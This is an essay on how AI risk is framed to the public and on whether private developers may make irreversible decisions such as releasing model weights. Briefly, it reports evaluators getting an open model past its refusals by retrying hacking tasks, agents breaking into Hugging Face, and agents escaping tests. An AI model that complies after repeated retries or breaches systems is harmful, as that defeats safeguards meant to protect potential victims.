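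Campaigners can also encourage fatalism by accident. Nisbet describes how Al Gore and many environmentalists presented climate change as a looming catastrophe, with drowned cities and stranded polar bears. He argues that such appeals are likely to make people fatalistic if nobody tells them what they can do about the threat. Opponents also easily dismissed the campaign as alarmism, which strengthened the party divide. His argument is about climate change, so it is only suggestive for AI. But Americans' views of AI companies already differ by party, and a frightening campaign led by one party's politicians could widen the gap.

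Both messages appear in public statements about AI. On 21 August 2017, the founders of more than a hundred robotics and AI companies, including Elon Musk, published an open letter urging the United Nations to act on autonomous weapons. They warned that once this Pandora's box was opened, it would be "hard to close". They used the image to call for precaution, since they thought there was still time to act.

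About two weeks later, USA Today quoted Musk as saying that AI would be the most likely cause of a third world war. Obozintsev uses the article as an example of the Pandora's box frame, although the quotation doesn't use that metaphor. On its own, the prediction is closer to fatalism because it includes no remedy. But Musk was not a fatalist. He had signed the letter, and he told *Fortune* the same year that he wasn't advocating a halt to AI development.

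The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave an optimistic version of the fatalist message in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He wrote that the AI cat was "already out of the bag", since anyone could learn to build AI from free material online. He concluded that people should use AI to defend themselves against its misuse rather than try to contain it. Like the Pandora's box image, his metaphor implies that AI can't be taken back. Whether that is true depends on technology and institutions.

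### One sentence of hope or alarm

Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) ran the largest experiment on the frame itself, reported in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*. In March 2020 they surveyed 1,936 American adults from AmeriSpeak, a probability-based panel. Everyone read a short definition of AI. A random quarter then read that some people say AI "can make people safer, improve lives, and solve many of the world's problems". Another quarter read that some say it "brings many dangers, will disrupt lives, and could spell the end of humanity". The third group read both sentences, and the fourth read neither.

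Participants then said how much they supported developing AI, funding research on it and banning it altogether. The researchers reverse-scored the answers about a ban and averaged the three answers into a score from 0 (strong opposition to AI) to 4 (strong support).

| What participants read | People | Average support |
|---|---|---|
| Social progress sentence | 504 | 2.59 |
| Both sentences | 473 | 2.55 |
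| Neither sentence | 469 | 2.50 |
| Pandora's box sentence | 490 | 2.41 |

Only the social progress and Pandora's box groups differed by more than chance could easily explain. Bingaman and colleagues estimated the difference at 0.17 standard deviations (Cohen's d), which is small. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who had read the hopeful social progress sentence would be more supportive about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if the sentences made no difference. In the same survey, women's support was 0.21 points lower than that of otherwise similar men, a slightly larger gap than the 0.18 points between the two frames.

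Neither group differed clearly from the people who read no frame. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the hopeful sentence raised support, the alarming Pandora's box sentence lowered it, or both had a small effect.

The researchers also randomly assigned participants to see an Amazon Echo Dot and the Siri logo, two friendly-looking robots, a Terminator and other menacing film AIs, or no picture. The pictures had no clear effect by themselves, but they changed the effect of the text. Support was highest (2.70) among people who saw the hopeful sentence with the Echo and Siri, and lowest (2.22) among those who saw the alarming sentence with the film villains. Comparing the highest and lowest of 16 small groups exaggerates the gap somewhat. Still, a picture of a menacing robot may have little effect unless it accompanies a frightening claim.

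The alarming sentence is also an incomplete version of the Pandora's box frame. It describes AI as dangerous but not as irreversible, and it recommends neither precaution nor resignation. These omissions may have weakened its effect on support for a ban, because a ban makes little sense to people unless they think the box is still shut.

### Students, news followers and artists

Obozintsev's earlier experiment used longer texts and far fewer people. In March 2018, 176 students at an American university read one of four versions of a newspaper article about software that detects emotions. The social progress version described better medical treatment and diets. In the Pandora's box version, insurers might raise the fees of customers who seemed depressed, and employers might reprimand bored staff. A third version contained both sets of claims, and a fourth contained neither.

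In the one statistically significant framing result, students who read both sets of claims felt more hopeful and enthusiastic than the separate effects of the two frames would predict. Obozintsev suggests that an article may seem more credible if it admits the dangers. But she ran about three dozen tests, and chance alone would be expected to produce one or two such results at the usual threshold, so the finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

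Her questionnaire also asked students how far they agreed that they trusted the AI industry's leaders and innovators to keep the risks to people low. The average answer was almost exactly neutral (2.99 on a scale from 1 to 5), and the frames didn't change it detectably. But with so few students, the experiment would usually miss an effect smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations, which is more than twice the difference that Bingaman and colleagues found. A modest effect on trust in the leaders is still quite possible.

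A survey can show which frames people already have in mind, whereas an experiment gives them one. Brewer and colleagues asked Bingaman's 1,936 participants what first came to mind when they thought about AI. Almost half gave a neutral answer such as "robots" or "computers". Another 13% mentioned a Pandora's box idea, such as machines taking over, surveillance or lost jobs, and 9% mentioned social progress. In news coverage over the following months, social progress appeared in 55% of items and Pandora's box in 33%. Either people had not simply absorbed the news, or alarming ideas stayed with them longer.

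The researchers re-interviewed 1,205 of the participants that autumn. Those who had said they followed technology news nearly every day became more supportive of AI than those who rarely followed it, by about 0.3 points on the same scale, after allowing for their earlier opinions, age, education and other traits. Brewer and colleagues attribute this to the mostly favourable coverage. Interviewing people twice gives stronger evidence than a single survey, but the researchers did not assign anyone to read the news, so technology enthusiasts may follow it closely and also warm to AI for other reasons.

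A later experiment by some of the same researchers, *Artists or art thieves?* (Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues, 2024), found clearer effects. In December 2022, the researchers recruited 1,035 Americans from opt-in panels, with quotas to match the population. They showed participants real tweets about AI image generators, except for one group that saw no tweet.

| Tweet | Change in support for AI art, compared with no tweet (scale 0–4) |
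|---|---|
| An AI company's founder calls AI art real art | +0.23 |
| An artist says he is "extremely concerned" | −0.28 |
| CNN reports that artists are furious | −0.16 (could be chance) |
| The New York Times describes both sides of a dispute | −0.08 (could be chance) |

These results show that a message can move opinion in either direction from where it would otherwise have been, which the earlier experiment could not show. Image generators were new, so many participants probably had no firm opinion of them. The tweets also contained pictures and came from real people and news organisations, which may have made them more persuasive than one sentence beginning "some say". Because the tweets combined these elements, Brewer and colleagues can't tell whether the words, the pictures or the source had the effect. The tweets barely changed beliefs about whether the generators would take artists'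 jobs or steal their styles, so people apparently adjusted their approval more readily than their predictions.

### Trust in the machine

*Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* (Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger, 2026) reports two German experiments that measured trust directly, though in an AI system rather than in technology leaders. The researchers recruited adults from an online panel in August 2025 and compared a progress frame with a risk frame that stressed uncertainty, harm and accountability. This risk frame is broader and milder than the Pandora's box frame. Neither experiment included an article without a frame, so the results can't show which frame changed opinion.

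In the first experiment, 862 people read an article about a chatbot that had answered patients' questions better than doctors. Silva Luna and colleagues report that the progress frame raised trust in the AI by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.69) among readers whose article described the chatbot in neutral terms. The frame made almost no difference when the article described the chatbot as warm and empathetic (about 0.03 points) or as precise and objective (about −0.05 points). These last two figures were calculated by adding the relevant coefficients from the study.

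In the second experiment, 868 people read an article about AI and labour shortages that emphasised either progress or risk, then talked to a chatbot about a different subject. The frame had no clear direct effect on how much they trusted the AI. People who read the progress article were less afraid, and less fearful people trusted the AI more, but this indirect effect was only about 0.05 points. The researchers did not randomly assign fear, so the people the article frightened may already have been wary of chatbots. The results suggest that a conversation with an AI system can matter more than an article read a few minutes earlier.

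### Messages about bias and power

FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (May 2026) describes tests of more than thirty messages. The institute, a nonprofit that advises campaigners on how to present social issues, surveyed 7,867 American adults between July 2022 and March 2023, partly before the release of ChatGPT. Participants came from an opt-in panel, and each of the three surveys included a group that read no message.

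None of the messages used the Pandora's box frame. Most were about bias in AI, and some were about the power of the people who control it. The institute compared a message that AI echoes society's biases with one that it also echoes the interests of the powerful. Among people who read about power, agreement that biased generative AI causes harm was 6.5% higher than in the unframed group. Among those who read only about bias, it was under 2% higher. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to a published result for the public accountability frame.

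Another pair of messages described the people who choose the data, design the system and put its results to use. Participants who read them were less likely to agree that AI doesn't need humans, by about 4% for one version and 6% for the other. Such messages could weaken the Pandora's box frame, because a technology that depends on people at every stage is harder to imagine escaping on its own. They also give the audience somebody to hold responsible.

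The FrameWorks Institute reports figures only for the messages that support its recommendations. When researchers test dozens of messages on several outcomes, some will do well by chance, so readers need the results for all the messages to judge the successful ones. The surveys also included statements about whether companies would reduce bias in their AI, which come close to measuring trust in the makers, but the institute's supplement gives no results for them.

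### Lasting effects, rival frames and trust in the makers

All these experiments measured opinion shortly after people had seen a message once. Brewer and colleagues note that earlier research on how long such effects last is mixed, and that the effects they found could be short-lived. An effect might grow stronger if people hear the same frame repeatedly, or disappear if they later hear a rival one. The panel study covered six months, but it recorded how often people followed technology news, not which frames they saw. Researchers would have to question the same participants again after some weeks to find out how long an effect lasts.

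Outside an experiment, people rarely hear only one side. In Bingaman's experiment, support among those who read both sentences was close to support among those who read neither, and the two-sided tweet about AI art also had no clear effect. Both results fit the idea that opposing frames cancel out, though this may not happen if one frame is much more frequent or comes from a more credible source. News about AI was mostly favourable in 2020, but the balance may have changed since people began reading about AI agents that escaped their tests. If frequency matters most, news coverage could now lower support among the people who follow it, whereas in 2020 it raised their support.

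Support for AI is also different from trust in its makers. A person may want universities to continue AI research and still think no company should decide when to release a powerful model. Another may be very afraid of AI and therefore trust a developer that seems cautious. When a chief executive warns of disaster, some listeners may think he is being honest and others that he is boasting about his product's power. Researchers could test these effects on trust by randomly varying the speaker (an executive, an independent scientist or an official) and the message (the box is still shut, or it is already open), then asking participants whom they trust to decide about the next release. None of the studies described here did this, and only the 176 students in Obozintsev's study answered a published question about trust in the industry's leaders.

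## The argument that advanced AI cannot be taken back

The image of Pandora's box is also an argument about who should make certain decisions:

1. Nobody can reverse some decisions about advanced AI.
2. The harm from a wrong decision could fall on everyone.
3. A single developer can make such a decision alone.
4. Therefore, no single actor should decide.

The three premises are factual, and each is true of only some AI decisions. The conclusion also needs a moral principle, for example that nobody may expose everyone else to a permanent danger without their consent.

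### Hosted models, published weights and known methods

A company that hosts a model runs it on computers it controls and lets customers use it over the internet. It can watch for misuse, ban users, add safeguards and withdraw the model. The company permanently loses these options if it publishes the weights, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). Anyone can then copy the model, run it where the developer can't monitor it and undo the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. AISI's testers hardly needed to undo this training. When DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, refused some of their hacking tasks, they tried again a few times until it complied.

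Permanence is also one of the attractions of published weights. A hospital can run such a model privately and build its records system around it, knowing that the developer can't change or discontinue it. An irreversible decision can be a good one, but a mistake will last, so it is worth waiting for better evidence if waiting does little harm. A developer that delays a release can usually still go ahead later, although patients who needed a medicine in the meantime can't get that time back.

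Withdrawing a hosted model stops further use but doesn't undo what people have already done with it. An attacker who used it to find a weakness in a bank's software still knows about the weakness. Customers may also have come to depend on the model, as the US Defense Department did on Claude.

Nobody can withdraw the knowledge that a method works. Once one company has shown that something is possible, its rivals can invest in it with much less fear of wasting their money. OpenAI disclosed little about how it trained o1, a model that reasons at length before answering. Within months, DeepSeek had a model that rivalled o1 at a thirtieth of the cost, according to *Open-weight models*, a research collection from Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. DeepSeek's researchers may have been working on the method anyway, so it is unclear how much they owed to OpenAI's example.

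Publishing a model's weights is therefore fully irreversible. Hosting a model is irreversible mainly because competitors learn from it, and this can matter soon. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year.

### Bostrom's urn of inventions

In his 2019 essay *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. People can take balls out but can't put them back, meaning that they can't undo an invention. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has not drawn a black ball yet, and attributes this to luck rather than care.

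Nick Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" illustrates the danger by imagining that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. In this scenario, the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, discovers this and wants to keep it secret. Few of his colleagues will stop publishing unless he tells them why, but telling them spreads the secret. Even a government ban on physics research would fail eventually, because students would guess the reason for it and scientists abroad would make the same discovery. In reality, a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce, but Szilard had no way of knowing that in advance.

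Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as 15% of the world's population dying, or global economic output falling by more than half for over a decade. At present, states can't reliably stop small groups from acting, no body can reliably make states cooperate, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. Bostrom thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, but he doesn't claim that it is true.

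Even if the urn contains a black ball, the next AI model may well not be one. Drawing blindly is also a poor analogy for AI development, because developers can test a model before releasing it. Bostrom allows for this by suggesting that the balls might differ in texture, which would give people some clue to a ball's colour before they draw it. He also imagines many prospectors reaching into the urn at once, which is closer to companies competing to develop AI.

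The evidence so far shows that open models can do serious harm, though nothing near Bostrom's threshold. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received them. It did so for six releases, at about $1,000 each. Open models also help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents broke into in July, used the earlier GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. A critic quoted in the article says that attackers still adapt faster than defenders, since a hospital can't change tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

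The premise that harm could fall on everyone is therefore the least certain of the three. It is only a claim that such harm is possible, but a developer deciding whether to release a system needs to know how likely the harm is, and nobody has a reliable estimate.

### Why one mistaken developer is enough

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) examines what happens when any one of several well-meaning actors can take a step that affects them all. In one example, twenty nations can each cool the planet by spraying sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it, but one thinks it will do more good than harm and sprays, so the temperature drops for everybody. The most optimistic nation decides the outcome, and the most optimistic estimate in a group is usually too high. Auctions have the same problem, known as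 the winner's curse, because the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth.

Suppose five developers could each release a harmful model, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five hold back is 0.9^5, or 59%, so the chance that at least one releases it is 41%. If at least three of the five have to agree that it is safe before anyone can release it, the chance of release falls to 0.9%.

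Requiring developers to agree before a release can block beneficial models. Suppose each of five developers independently has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting to a beneficial model. If all five must agree, they block 41% of beneficial releases.

| Who decides | Harmful releases that go ahead | Beneficial releases blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any one developer can release | 41% | 0.001% |
| One developer decides for all five | 10% | 10% |
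| Three of the five must agree | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five must agree | 0.001% | 41% |

A majority vote is the most accurate rule here if approving a harmful release is as bad as blocking a beneficial one. If half of all proposed releases are harmful, requiring all five to agree does better than a majority vote only when a harmful release is more than about 47 times as bad as a blocked beneficial one. If only one proposal in a hundred is harmful, it has to be more than about 4,600 times as bad. Irreversibility makes a harmful release worse by comparison, since developers can reconsider a blocked release next year but can't recall published weights.

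Small risks also add up over many decisions. If developers face ten harmful proposals of this kind, the chance that somebody releases at least one is 99.5% when each developer can act alone and about 8% when they decide by majority vote.

In Bostrom and colleagues' model, each developer's estimate of a release's value is the true value plus a random error. If the release is as harmful as a typical error is large (one standard deviation), each developer has a 16% chance of thinking it beneficial. With four developers, the chance that at least one of them releases it is about 50%. If the release is three times as harmful, that chance is below 1% even with five developers. The curse therefore applies mainly to releases whose danger is easy to miss. These could include a catastrophic AI model if its dangerous abilities didn't appear in tests.

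A developer can reduce the risk without consulting anyone by considering why its rivals have held back. If three others could have released a similar model and chose not to, they may have noticed a danger that it missed. Under Bostrom and colleagues' assumptions, each of four developers should go ahead only if its estimate of the benefit exceeds one standard deviation of its own error. But rivals' restraint is evidence only if they had a choice, and a company that is still training its model doesn't have one yet.

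The curse alone doesn't rule out giving a single actor the authority to decide. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the group could avoid it by letting its tallest member decide for everyone. That person would make mistakes no more often than anyone else, as the table's second row shows. The calculation counts only against letting each developer act when the others decline. Objecting to a single decision-maker requires other reasons, such as the greater accuracy of a vote or the lack of consent from those affected.

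The unilateralist's curse also counts against vetoes. When everyone must agree, any one member can block a good proposal, as each of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can. A rule meant to stop one company from releasing advanced AI could also let a single company or government block AI that would cure a disease.

### When developers share the same errors

The figures in the table are based on the assumption that one developer's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. In practice, AI developers hire from the same small pool of researchers, read the same papers and use many of the same safety tests. If one of those tests misses a danger, every developer that uses it may miss it too.

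If their errors were perfectly correlated, all five would be right or wrong together, and the chance of a harmful release would be 10% under every rule. Partial correlation gives results in between. If the developers reach one shared verdict half the time, because they all depend on the same test, and judge independently otherwise, the chance of a harmful release is about 25% when any one can act and 5.4% when three must agree. Correlation makes unilateral action less dangerous than the simple calculation suggests, but also makes voting much less protective.

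A bias that all the developers share does more damage. Bostrom and colleagues assume that everyone wants what is best for all, but real developers also want customers and fear being overtaken. If commercial pressure raises each developer's chance of wrongly approving a harmful model to 30%, at least one releases it 83% of the time, and a majority vote approves it 16% of the time. If each developer's chance rises to 60%, a majority vote approves it 68% of the time, which is worse than letting one randomly chosen developer decide.

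The choice of voters therefore matters as much as the number of votes needed. Bostrom and colleagues note that a vote among those able to take a step may exclude people who could have gained that ability but thought the step too dangerous to prepare for. For example, someone who thinks nobody should build very powerful AI is unlikely to run a company that builds it. Outsiders who use different tests and don't profit from the release would be less likely to share the developers' errors, but they would also know less about the model.

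### Unilateral action in history

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people in this position should act alone less often. They could share their evidence, follow existing laws, or act only if they expect a majority would approve. The researchers admit that history may count against the principle, since many advances came from people their contemporaries wanted to stop. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, and most people with access to them would presumably have voted against leaking them. An online reply, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, uses this admission to argue that unilateral action has mostly done good.

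The historical record is hard to interpret because people may remember successes better than failures. In 1859, Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two rabbits into Australia for hunting, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that people in past centuries deferred too much to authority, and that some rashness therefore brought them closer to the right balance. That may have changed now that science rewards being first and original.

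Ellsberg's case also differs from the release of a powerful model because he exposed officials to criticism from the public they served. If millions of outsiders had been given a vote, many would have supported him. A developer that publishes dangerous weights gives the public no comparable power over decision-makers. The historical objection is a good reason not to require unanimous approval for every new idea, but it does little to support a private right to take irreversible steps.

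### "Someone else will build it"

In an essay published in January 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei predicted "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). A developer who thinks powerful AI is inevitable can easily conclude that refusing to build it would achieve nothing, because someone else will build the same system anyway. Amodei didn't say this about his own company in the essay.

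This reply assumes that a rival could build the system soon, that the rival would be no more careful, and that the developer's own work does not speed the rival up. Several organisations, including Epoch AI, AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have published evidence on the first assumption, mostly by measuring how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones.

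| Evaluator and date | Comparison with the closed frontier | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open models, general ability | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | About 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber tasks | 6 to 7 months |

The estimates vary with the tests. V4 Pro was only about two months behind on the results DeepSeek published. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and included some that are not public, which developers can't easily prepare for. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, likewise concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The gap may also be widest in the most dangerous skills. A joint British and American test found Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, far behind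 the leading American models at attacking software, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

Closed rivals are even closer in ability. In February 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all released models that scored between 155 and 157 on Epoch AI's index of general ability, and the differences between them were smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. If any one American developer had stopped then, at least two others would have remained at the same level. The claim that a rival could soon build a similar system is therefore well supported.

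But these lags measure how fast others follow a leader that keeps advancing. Followers can study the leader's products, hire its staff and train their own models on its models' answers, a technique called distillation. If the leader stopped, a rival four months behind would match the leader's last model fairly soon, but it would then have to find the next advance without an example to follow, and the lags don't measure how long that would take. When a developer says its rivals are only months behind, its own releases may be helping them keep up.

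A delay of a few months is also useful. Bostrom argues that even if people will eventually develop every possible technology, the timing and order still matter. Ideally, protective technologies arrive before the destructive ones they protect against. AISI similarly describes the lag between closed and open models as a short period when defenders with access to the best closed models can strengthen their systems before similar abilities become available without safeguards. This gives a developer a reason to keep dangerous weights private even if an open model will match them within months.

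A developer may be right that stopping alone would achieve little, but that isn't enough to justify building advanced AI. Suppose two developers would both rather wait until they understand their models better, but each builds because it expects the other to continue. Both end up with a result that neither wanted. The sensible remedy is an agreement to wait, with some way of checking that both keep it. To justify building, a developer would also have to show that no such agreement is possible and that the world is safer if it gets there before its rival. The argument is even weaker if the developer hasn't tried to reach an agreement.

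The history of the atomic bomb shows how easily people can misjudge a rival. In 1939, the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could produce an enormous explosion, and he decided to tell no one. When war broke out, he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues, which, according to Bostrom and colleagues, set off Britain's bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat, and he left the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb. Many of the scientists who had joined it for fear of a German bomb kept working after Germany's defeat. The Soviet Union, however, did build a bomb, and tested it four years after the war. Spies inside the Manhattan Project helped, though Bostrom thinks the Soviets would have needed only another year or two without them.

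Restraint by one developer achieves little, and coordination is difficult, because nearly everyone who matters has to take part. The White House's voluntary scheme for reviewing frontier models doesn't yet cover open-weight models, according to The Next Web, so a careful American company could comply while a competitor released a similar model with open weights. For the most dangerous technologies, Bostrom thinks full protection would require strong global governance and constant surveillance of everyone. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that such surveillance wouldn't help even if some future technology would by default destroy civilisation. A government with that much power would also be very hard to remove, so the remedy could be irreversible too. Frontier AI may need less drastic measures for now, because training a leading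 model takes so many specialised chips that few organisations can do it.

### The recombinant DNA moratorium

Biologists once faced a similar decision and paused their research. By the early 1970s they could join DNA from different organisms, and some feared this might create dangerous microbes. In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to a moratorium on this research until they could discuss its safety. According to Bostrom and colleagues, it held until February 1975, when scientists met at Asilomar in California and broadly agreed on guidelines for resuming the work.

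Any well-equipped laboratory could have ignored the moratorium, and one that did might have made an important discovery first. The moratorium held, which is evidence against the claim that somebody will always go ahead. It is only one case, however, and a favourable one. The scientists mostly worked in universities on public money, many of them knew one another, and they were asking for a pause of months rather than years. AI companies have investors and paying customers, and some of their competitors are in a country the American government treats as a rival. The moratorium also lasted about eight months, roughly as long as open models now take to catch up with closed ones. If a leading AI developer paused alone for that long, it could lose most of its lead over open models.

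Critics of Asilomar objected to who had made the decisions. Senator Edward Kennedy praised the scientists for considering the social consequences of their work, but complained that they alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium. Attendees concentrated on laboratory safety, which they understood best, and largely set aside whether people should alter organisms at all and how governments might use that ability. An accident would have affected the public, who had no say in which risks were acceptable.

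The biologists did well by the standard of the Pandora's box argument, because no single laboratory decided for the rest. Kennedy's complaint would apply equally to five AI companies that voted on each other's releases. They might catch one company's mistake by voting, but people who build AI would still be making the decision.

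## Whether private companies may decide for everyone

Senator Kennedy's complaint about Asilomar would have held even if the biologists had got everything right, because it concerned who made the decision. Applied to frontier developers, it becomes an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody may impose a grave risk on people who can't avoid it without having a right to do so.
2. Such a right comes from the consent of the people at risk, or from an authority that answers to them.
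3. Frontier developers have neither.
4. Therefore, frontier developers may not decide alone to impose such risks.

The conclusion means that a company building advanced AI needs authorisation for the dangerous steps from somebody with the right to give it. It doesn't forbid the building itself, and it doesn't apply to the many decisions that put nobody in grave danger, such as what a subscription costs.

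### Risk, permission and consent

Drivers and chemical plants also endanger strangers, and few people think that a careful driver wrongs the pedestrians she passes. A critic may ask why AI needs a special right if ordinary innovation doesn't. But drivers act under public authority. Legislatures set speed limits and require licences and insurance, and most people at risk on the roads also benefit from them. More dangerous products face stricter control. In an article for The Conversation, republished by the South African site Stuff, two McGill University researchers point out that a regulator can refuse a new drug or block a nuclear reactor even if its maker thinks it is safe.

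Deciding which risks are grave is harder. A one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people amounts to one expected death, while a one-in-a-thousand chance amounts to a thousand. Nobody can estimate such chances reliably for AI, and developers have raised alarms that look excessive now. Blaze Media's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) recalls that in 2019 OpenAI, where Amodei was research director, withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of fake news, impersonation and spam. No catastrophe followed, and the model looks primitive today. A developer's warning is therefore not enough to show that a risk is grave. Reassurance from a developer is not enough to settle the matter either, because a company that could decide by itself how grave a risk is would already have the power to decide for everyone.

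A company can reply to the second premise that the law permits whatever it doesn't forbid. Free people don't have to ask before they act, and the state needs a reason to stop them. This presumption works well when courts can remedy harm afterwards by making whoever caused it pay, but badly when a disaster would cost more than the company owns or kill the people who could claim compensation. It is also a rule about what the state may punish, not about what one person may do to another.

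The American government has arguably given companies permission to go ahead. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation and that legislation has largely stalled, although this could change when Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. An elected president who knows of the dangers and leaves the companies alone might count as an answerable authority that has let them proceed. But he answers only to Americans, and an engineered virus would spread to other countries. If his permission is insufficient for that reason, so is any other national government's permission for AI that could harm people abroad. Anyone who fully accepts the second premise must either want international authorisation or explain why foreigners count for less.

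Emergencies are an exception to the second premise. Someone who sees smoke may break down a neighbour's door without consent or authority, because there is no time to ask. This exception does not cover a developer that spends months training a model, since it has had time to ask.

Customers and investors do consent, which the third premise seems to overlook, but customers can accept risks only for themselves. Investors know something about what they are buying. Anthropic repeatedly warned them before it listed its shares on the Nasdaq in November 2026 that it would have to balance safety with its commercial interests, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news report. But shareholders usually vote in proportion to their shares, so the people with the most money have the most influence, even if others have more to lose.

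A developer might also argue that people would consent if they understood the benefits. It could ask them, but the result would depend on the question. Obsolete's November 2026 article *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* objects that companies invite the public to adjust their models but never ask whether to build a technology meant to replace human labour. Its author is sure that the public would say no. No country has held a vote on this, and the CBS News poll in September found that very few Americans wanted to stop AI completely. But the poll doesn't show that people consent to a machine that can do all their jobs, since they may want to keep AI without wanting that.

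### A stake in the answer

The argument so far would apply equally to a private individual with no financial stake in the decision. A company, however, profits from some decisions and not from others. Suppose a company worth $500 billion expects to make $10 billion by releasing a model that has a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $50 billion, five times the gain. But the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $5 billion, and the release looks profitable. Its managers can make the wrong decision without any bad intentions, just by doing what their shareholders want.

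Employees with moral concerns may not be able to correct this. The McGill researchers report in Stuff that many AI developers seriously question the ethics of their work but admit that other pressures can override these concerns. Companies also employ what the researchers call "ethics owners", who have to respond to outside criticism of the company while working inside it.

When a company has a conflict of interest, outsiders have less reason to accept its decision unchecked, even though the decision may be right. The same is true when a judge rules on a dispute about her own house. Public officials have conflicts of interest too. A defence ministry wants weapons, and a president may want good economic news before an election. The objection therefore supports giving the decision to a person or body with no stake in it, which won't always be a government.

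### Kind masters and private governments

A company with nothing to gain could still have too much power over other people. The philosopher Philip Pettit calls it domination when someone is subject to another's unchecked power, even if that power is used kindly. A standard example is a slave whose master lets him do as he likes. The slave is still unfree because he depends on his master's goodwill. Elected governments constantly interfere with people, for instance by taxing them, but in Pettit's view they don't dominate citizens who share control over what the government does.

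Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*, makes a similar objection to frontier developers, whose users in her view have "no exit and no voice". In April 2026, Anthropic held back its most capable model and offered it to about 50 vetted partners. Stanger thinks this may well have been responsible, but she objects that one company made so important a decision without public deliberation. The domination argument applies here because the company alone chose who would benefit, though the consent argument has little force, since keeping a model from the public exposes nobody to a new danger.

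Courts, safety laws and rivals all restrain companies, so they don't have a master's unlimited power. On Pettit's account, restraints of this kind reduce domination. Customers can also leave, though Stanger notes that they can't take the history of conversations and corrections that makes a system useful to them. She wants customers to be able to move this history between companies, as they can move a phone number. That would help customers, but switching companies can't protect people from harms such as an engineered virus.

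In *Private Government* (2017), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that employers often govern their workers, because they give orders, punish disobedience and allow workers no say in either. Defenders of this arrangement reply that workers can quit. Anderson compares this reply to denying that Mussolini was a dictator because Italians could emigrate.

AI companies likewise write rules for their users, enforce them by refusing requests or closing accounts, and change them without asking. But most people can give up a chatbot more easily than a job, so Anderson's idea fits best where an employer requires its staff to use a particular system. It fits badly for people who have never used one, because the company exposes them to risks but gives them no orders.

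Writers who want to stress AI companies' power often compare them to the East India Company, which collected taxes and administered justice in India. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review essay on AI and international law, adds that the East India Company once controlled half of global trade and had its own army. The comparison overstates the power of AI companies, which can't jail anyone. The essay concedes that they may not match the East India Company's economic or military power, but argues that their cultural and political influence is greater. AI research offers firmer evidence of a shift from public to private control. The models behind systems such as ChatGPT began in publicly funded universities, but in 2022 companies released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford's AI Index tracked.

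An organization can fix one of these faults without fixing the others. A nonprofit with no competitors could have no commercial interests and still dominate everyone. A company whose users elected its directors might govern those users fairly but still endanger people who aren't its users.

### The authority of OpenAI's board

OpenAI put a nonprofit board in charge to keep commercial interests from controlling its decisions. In November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, but he returned days later. In *We need to democratize AI*, Landemore and Tasioulas argue that the board lost so easily, despite its duty to protect humanity's interests, because it lacked legitimacy, which they define as "the authority to issue binding orders". They take no position on whether the board was right to dismiss him.

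Landemore and Tasioulas trace this partly to a lack of accountability. Four board members had made a decision that affected the company, its staff and indirectly everyone else, and explained only that Altman had not been candid with them. A basic kind of accountability, which Landemore and Tasioulas call deliberative, requires decision-makers to give reasons. In their view, the board had not given proper reasons to its employees or the public.

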